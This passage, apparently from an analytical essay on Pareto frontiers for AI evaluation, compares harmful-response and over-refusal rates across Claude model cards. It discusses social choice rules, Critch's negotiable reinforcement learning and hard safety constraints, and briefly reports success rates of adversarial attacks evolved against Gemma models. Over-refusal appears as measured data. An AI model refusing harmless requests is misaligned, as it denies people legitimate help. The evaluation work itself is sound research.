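The last two rows are comparable because the summary gives results for both models in the new category. Mythos Preview produced more harmful responses than Opus 4.6 but refused fewer harmless requests, so neither dominates. Almost all of the difference in harmful responses comes from the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25 per cent of the time. Without that category, the two models would be about equally safe on this test, and Mythos Preview would be clearly ahead on over-refusal. Whether Mythos Preview advanced on Opus 4.6 or made a different trade-off therefore depends on whether the new category is counted.

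Anthropic changed its tests at other points too. The contents page of what appears to be the Opus 4.6 card lists experimental, harder versions of both tests, and the Opus 4.5 card includes neither of these versions. Making the tests harder was a sensible response to scores near the maximum, but the new scores can't be added to the old series.

Later cards suggest both kinds of movement. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when used for programming, refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones, which looks like movement along a trade-off. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. All the models in the table come from one developer, so the series contains no independent estimate of the frontier and can't show how much of the change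 is catch-up and how much is frontier shift.

### Requirements for a valid series

The old and new systems have to answer the same questions. When an evaluator changes the test, a few systems should take both versions to show how much of the change in scores comes from the questions. Adversarial tests also need new attacks. In Mitra's study, attacks evolved against one Gemma generation produced harmful responses from another only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the time, while attacks evolved against the model itself succeeded 12.3 to 33.7 per cent of the time. A fixed set of old attacks can therefore make every new model look safe. A better series of tests would combine fixed prompts with a new search for attacks on each model, using the same method and amount of computing.

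The index requires re-testing old systems, because D₁(x₀) compares the old system with the new frontier on a common scale. Evaluators should therefore keep copies of open models and re-test closed ones before their developers withdraw them. The set of systems tested also affects the measured shift. If scores on one objective are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 40 systems will score about 3 points higher on average than the best of 10. An evaluator who tests 10 systems one year and 40 the next would therefore measure a frontier shift of about 3 points on average even if the systems had not improved.

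Sampling error is larger for a change in the gap than for a single score, because the change depends on four scores. In the worked example, the gap grew by 5 points. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the change in the gap has a standard error of 4 points, so the system may not have fallen behind. Using the same prompts for all four scores usually reduces this error.

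The judges and the definition of success also have to stay the same. Mitra's correction cut Gemma 4's rate from 33.9 to 12.3 per cent without any change in the model. Using the old definition for Gemma 3 and the new one for Gemma 4 would have given a fall of 56.4 points, from 68.7 to 12.3 per cent. The fall is 34.8 points under the old definition and 21.4 under the new one. Evaluators who store every response can rescore the whole series whenever they adopt a better judge.

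A test near its ceiling hides shifts in the frontier and makes weaker systems appear to catch up. Suppose the best system scores 99.8 on an easy test in both years while a weaker one goes from 90 to 95. The weaker system's efficiency rises from 0.90 to 0.95. On a harder test, the best system might go from 60 to 90 and the weaker one from 40 to 50, so the weaker system's efficiency would fall from 0.67 to 0.56. According to the commentary on the Opus 4.5 card, the test of harmful requests is saturated at 99.78 per cent, so later versions of that test can show a decline but hardly any progress.

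An evaluator who measures distance to a theoretical limit has to recompute the limit for each new base model. In the fifth section's example, the base model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and no policy within 0.832 nats of it could succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. If a new base model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the limit at the same divergence rises to about 98.5 per cent. If the trained model's success rate then rose from 70 to 80 per cent, it would reach the old limit, but its shortfall would grow from 10 points below the old limit to 18.5 points below the new one.

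## Choosing a point on the frontier when people disagree

Four systems scored on helpfulness and safety are at zero distance from the attained frontier: A (90, 60), B (80, 80), C (60, 90) and the system that refuses everything. Distance therefore can't help a developer choose among them. The choice depends on how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth, and on whose opinion about that counts.

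### Four rules for choosing

Suppose a company's product team cares only about helpfulness and its safety team only about safety. If they can't agree on A, B or C, the company keeps its old model, which scores (75, 30). The table shows the choice under each of four common rules. The last column shows the choice if the company reports safety out of 10 but keeps the equal weights. The threshold then becomes 8.5 and the old model scores (75, 3).

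| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | Choice with safety out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights: highest average | 75 | 80 | 75 | B | A |
| Threshold: most helpful with safety of at least 85 | fails | fails | 60 | C | C |
| Worst-off first: highest minimum | 60 | 80 | 60 | B | C |
| Nash bargaining: highest product of gains | 450 | 250 | worse than no deal | A | A |

With **fixed weights**, a point of safety is worth the same amount of helpfulness however much of each a system already has. The two scales need a common unit but not a common zero, since adding 20 to every safety score would raise all three averages by the same amount.

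**A minimum threshold** requires only a ranking of the systems on each objective, not an exchange rate between objectives. But a small change to the threshold can greatly change the result. A minimum safety score of 80 selects B, while a minimum of 81 selects C, which is 20 points less helpful. If mixtures of systems are allowed, this jump disappears, and a minimum of 85 selects an equal mixture of B and C at (70, 85).

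**Putting the worst-off objective first** assumes that a score of 60 for helpfulness is as bad as a score of 60 for safety, so the scales need a common zero as well as a common unit. The rule also allows any loss to the better-off objective in exchange for the smallest gain to the worse-off one, so it ranks (61, 61) above (100, 60).

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies this rule to groups. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would mostly reflect the largest group. But the groups' rewards, like Elo ratings, have no natural zero, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to pick a common zero, such as each group's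 average reward for the base model.

**Nash bargaining**, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

Here d is the fallback, in this case the old model. A offers gains of 15 and 30, and B offers 5 and 50. C would leave the product team worse off than no agreement. The rule needs no common unit, because reporting safety out of 10 divides every product by 10 without changing their order. The choice depends heavily on the fallback. If the old model scored (50, 30), the products would be 1,200 for A, 1,500 for B and 600 for C, and B would win. The product team therefore benefits from exaggerating how helpful the old model is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this incentive among the unsolved problems of negotiating over an AI system's behaviour.

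### Harsanyi's theorem

The same rules apply when each objective is one person's satisfaction, but few systems are then dominated. With thousands of users, nearly every system will be somebody's favourite, and no other system can dominate it.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 gives a reason to use fixed weights in this case. Suppose every person ranks gambles by expected utility, society does too, and they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that society prefers one gamble to another whenever everybody does. Then society's utility must have the form

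U = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ,

apart from a constant, with no negative weights. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Doubling all of Alice's utilities describes the same preferences, and halving her weight cancels the change, so a weight of one half has no meaning until somebody decides how to compare her utility with other people's.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities is essential. Critch showed this with an example in which two people own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob thinks the probability is only 0.1. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 of a cake by their own beliefs. Both therefore prefer this bet to an equal split, which would give each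 of them half a cake.

Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to settle such bets. After observations o, it maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

where Pⱼ(o) is the probability that person j gave to those observations, given the robot's actions, and Eⱼ is an average according to that person's beliefs. The starting weights stay fixed, but the effective weights wⱼPⱼ(o) shift towards whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes their shares of the total weight to 0.9 and 0.1. When people share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. (A starting weight of zero needs care, because it also allows policies that waste things the neglected person would have wanted.)

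To prove this, Critch treats the starting weights as the odds of an imaginary coin. The coin selects Alice or Bob, and the world then works as that person believes and only that person's utility counts. The best policy for this problem maximises the weighted sum of their expected utilities. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule changes the probability that the coin selected Alice, and her effective weight changes with it.

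If utility is simply the amount of cake, a robot with equal fixed weights is indifferent between all divisions and could follow the bet by chance. Critch excludes this by making half a cake worth 20 and a whole one worth 30. The bet is then worth 27 to each person and the equal split 20. With equal fixed weights the robot always splits the cake, and no other fixed weights give both people 27. If the two people disagreed only mildly, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the bet would be worth only 18 to each, so the robot should split the cake.

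Small differences in accuracy compound over time. If Alice assigned a probability of 0.6 to each of ten successive observations and Bob assigned 0.4, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent in a small grid world. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted goal 2 and believed each move failed with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves, the second owner's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent of its original value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight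 dropped permanently to zero.

### Whether the gains are real

Alice and Bob together expect 1.8 cakes from a bet over one cake. If the true probability of red is q, their average shares are q and 1 − q, so they can't both average more than half the cake. With Critch's utilities, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30 for any q, compared with 40 from an equal split. If q is between one third and two thirds, both of them do worse than if they had split the cake equally.

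The economist Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that society need not respect this kind of agreement. Alice and Bob prefer the same policy for incompatible reasons, but the usual Pareto principle treats them as if they agreed about the facts. Mongin wrote the paper in 1997, and it had considerable influence before it was first published in 2016.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, proposed that society should defer to unanimous preferences only when the choice involves identical beliefs. Society's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted averages of individuals' utilities and probabilities. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, the average probability of red is 0.5, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, and the robot splits the cake. If Alice proves right, the robot doesn't reward her with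 more cake, but it can still trust her predictions more, because updating an average of beliefs gives more weight to the better predictor.

Other economists have looked for a less strict condition. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* counts unanimous preferences only under beliefs that society considers reasonable, so somebody has to decide which beliefs are reasonable.

Critch's work suggests a reply to Mongin, although neither he nor his co-authors present it as one. He assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If they are free to walk away, each will judge the deal by their own beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies this to two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. A shared system that ignores their differing beliefs will look less attractive to both, so they may race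 to build separate systems instead, leaving less time for safety.

This reply is convincing about what negotiators would sign, but it doesn't show that the outcome is good for them. It also depends on the loser keeping to the agreement. Critch and Russell hope for easier negotiations only on that condition, and the grid-world experiment shows why it is doubtful. Once the agent turned towards goal 1, the second owner's expected future reward fell sharply. A country in that position might try to take back control, and the agreement would then only have postponed the race.

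The dispute also affects measured distance. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob could each gain 7 points by replacing the equal split with the bet, so the split is 7 points short of the frontier. If the same probabilities are used for both of them, whatever those probabilities are, no option dominates the split and its distance is zero. An evaluator who uses people's expectations as objectives therefore has to say whose probabilities were used to calculate them.

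### Whose preferences count

Many people affected by an AI system have no part in a negotiation like Alice and Bob's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He distinguishes shareholders, who build, sell, regulate or use a system, from stakeholders, whom it affects. The most serious conflicts arise when the two groups are different people.

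LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers train it on arrest records, which reflect where the police have been as well as where crimes occurred. The software sends more officers to heavily policed areas, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The software could be on the frontier for predictive accuracy and cost. It would usually remain undominated if the residents' interests were added as a third objective, for the reason given in the seventh section. But the added objective would give the city a reason to choose a different system on the frontier, since the software might serve residents far less well than the best available system.

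A score for misalignment also depends on who counts. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define it as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population, human or AI, have incompatible goals. If six people want one thing and four want something incompatible, the score is

2 × 6 × 4 / (10 × 9) = 0.53.

Counting only the six people gives a score of zero. Adding 100 AI agents that agree with those six gives a score of 0.07, although the ten people still disagree just as much. The basic version of the score weights all agents equally, so a company could improve the score by deploying more copies of its own system.

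LaCroix concludes that alignment requires institutions that let affected people inspect systems and contest decisions. He considers the alternative that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure. He accepts that this could reduce conflict over who decides, but points out that some participants would still have more power and information than others and that the resulting objectives could still be badly measured.

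He goes too far in claiming that, for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. He argues that developers could use a reliable measure of the gap between a proxy and the true objective to build a better proxy. But a panel of affected people could judge a sample of a system's decisions reliably and still be far too slow to supply a training signal. He is right that every benchmark contains a judgement about which errors matter, and this applies to every frontier drawn from benchmark scores.

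### Constraints that rule out trading

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can compensate for any loss on another. Many people reject this for some acts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which are limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, rather than goals to be weighed against others. A similar constraint on a language model might forbid any help with building a biological weapon, no matter how many legitimate biology questions the model then has to refuse.

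A hard constraint removes systems from the feasible set F:

F′ = { x in F : the system that scores x obeys the constraint }.

Suppose testers discover that B is the only one of the five systems that helps with biological weapons, a fact hidden by its average safety score of 80. We then remove B from the feasible set, and the distances of D (70, 70) and E (65, 80) from the frontier change as follows.

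| Measure, in points | D before | D after | E before | E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains on both objectives, staircase | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal gains on both objectives, mixtures | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Gain in helpfulness only, staircase | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

D and E look closer to the frontier although neither has improved. A constraint can never increase the distance of a system that obeys it, because it only removes other systems from the comparison. An evaluator can report the distance with and without the constraint, and the difference estimates the loss due to the constraint. That loss would disappear if someone built a system as good as B that obeyed the constraint (the sixth section discusses when a loss is unavoidable). For B itself, the evaluator should report the violation, since readers could take a distance of zero to mean that nothing needs fixing.

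Such a constraint is hard to apply literally. A language model that samples its words gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so requiring zero risk would exclude nearly all models. In practice the constraint becomes a very low limit on the rate of violations. Even that is hard to check, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent tests without a violation. The limit also has to cover total use, since a risk of one in a million per request would produce about ten violations over ten million requests. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a similar problem for absolute moral rules, which is that several acts can each stay below a permitted level of risk while together exceeding it.

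Critics can reply that any such limit implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone states it. If the company can mix B and C, each extra point of required safety reduces helpfulness by two points, and whoever sets the minimum at 85 instead of 84 has accepted that loss. One defence of hard constraints is that they don't depend on case-by-case estimates of harm and benefit. Those estimates may be badly wrong, and a user can invent a story in which the benefit seems to justify the harm. This argument is strongest for rare and catastrophic harms, where a mistaken exception does far more damage than a mistaken refusal.

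People can disagree about constraints as well as weights. Suppose the safety team requires a safety score of at least 85 and the product team requires a helpfulness score of at least 75. No system or mixture in the example satisfies both, because helpfulness can be at most 70 when safety is 85. The feasible set is then empty, so the distance is undefined until one team relaxes its requirement or someone builds a better system.
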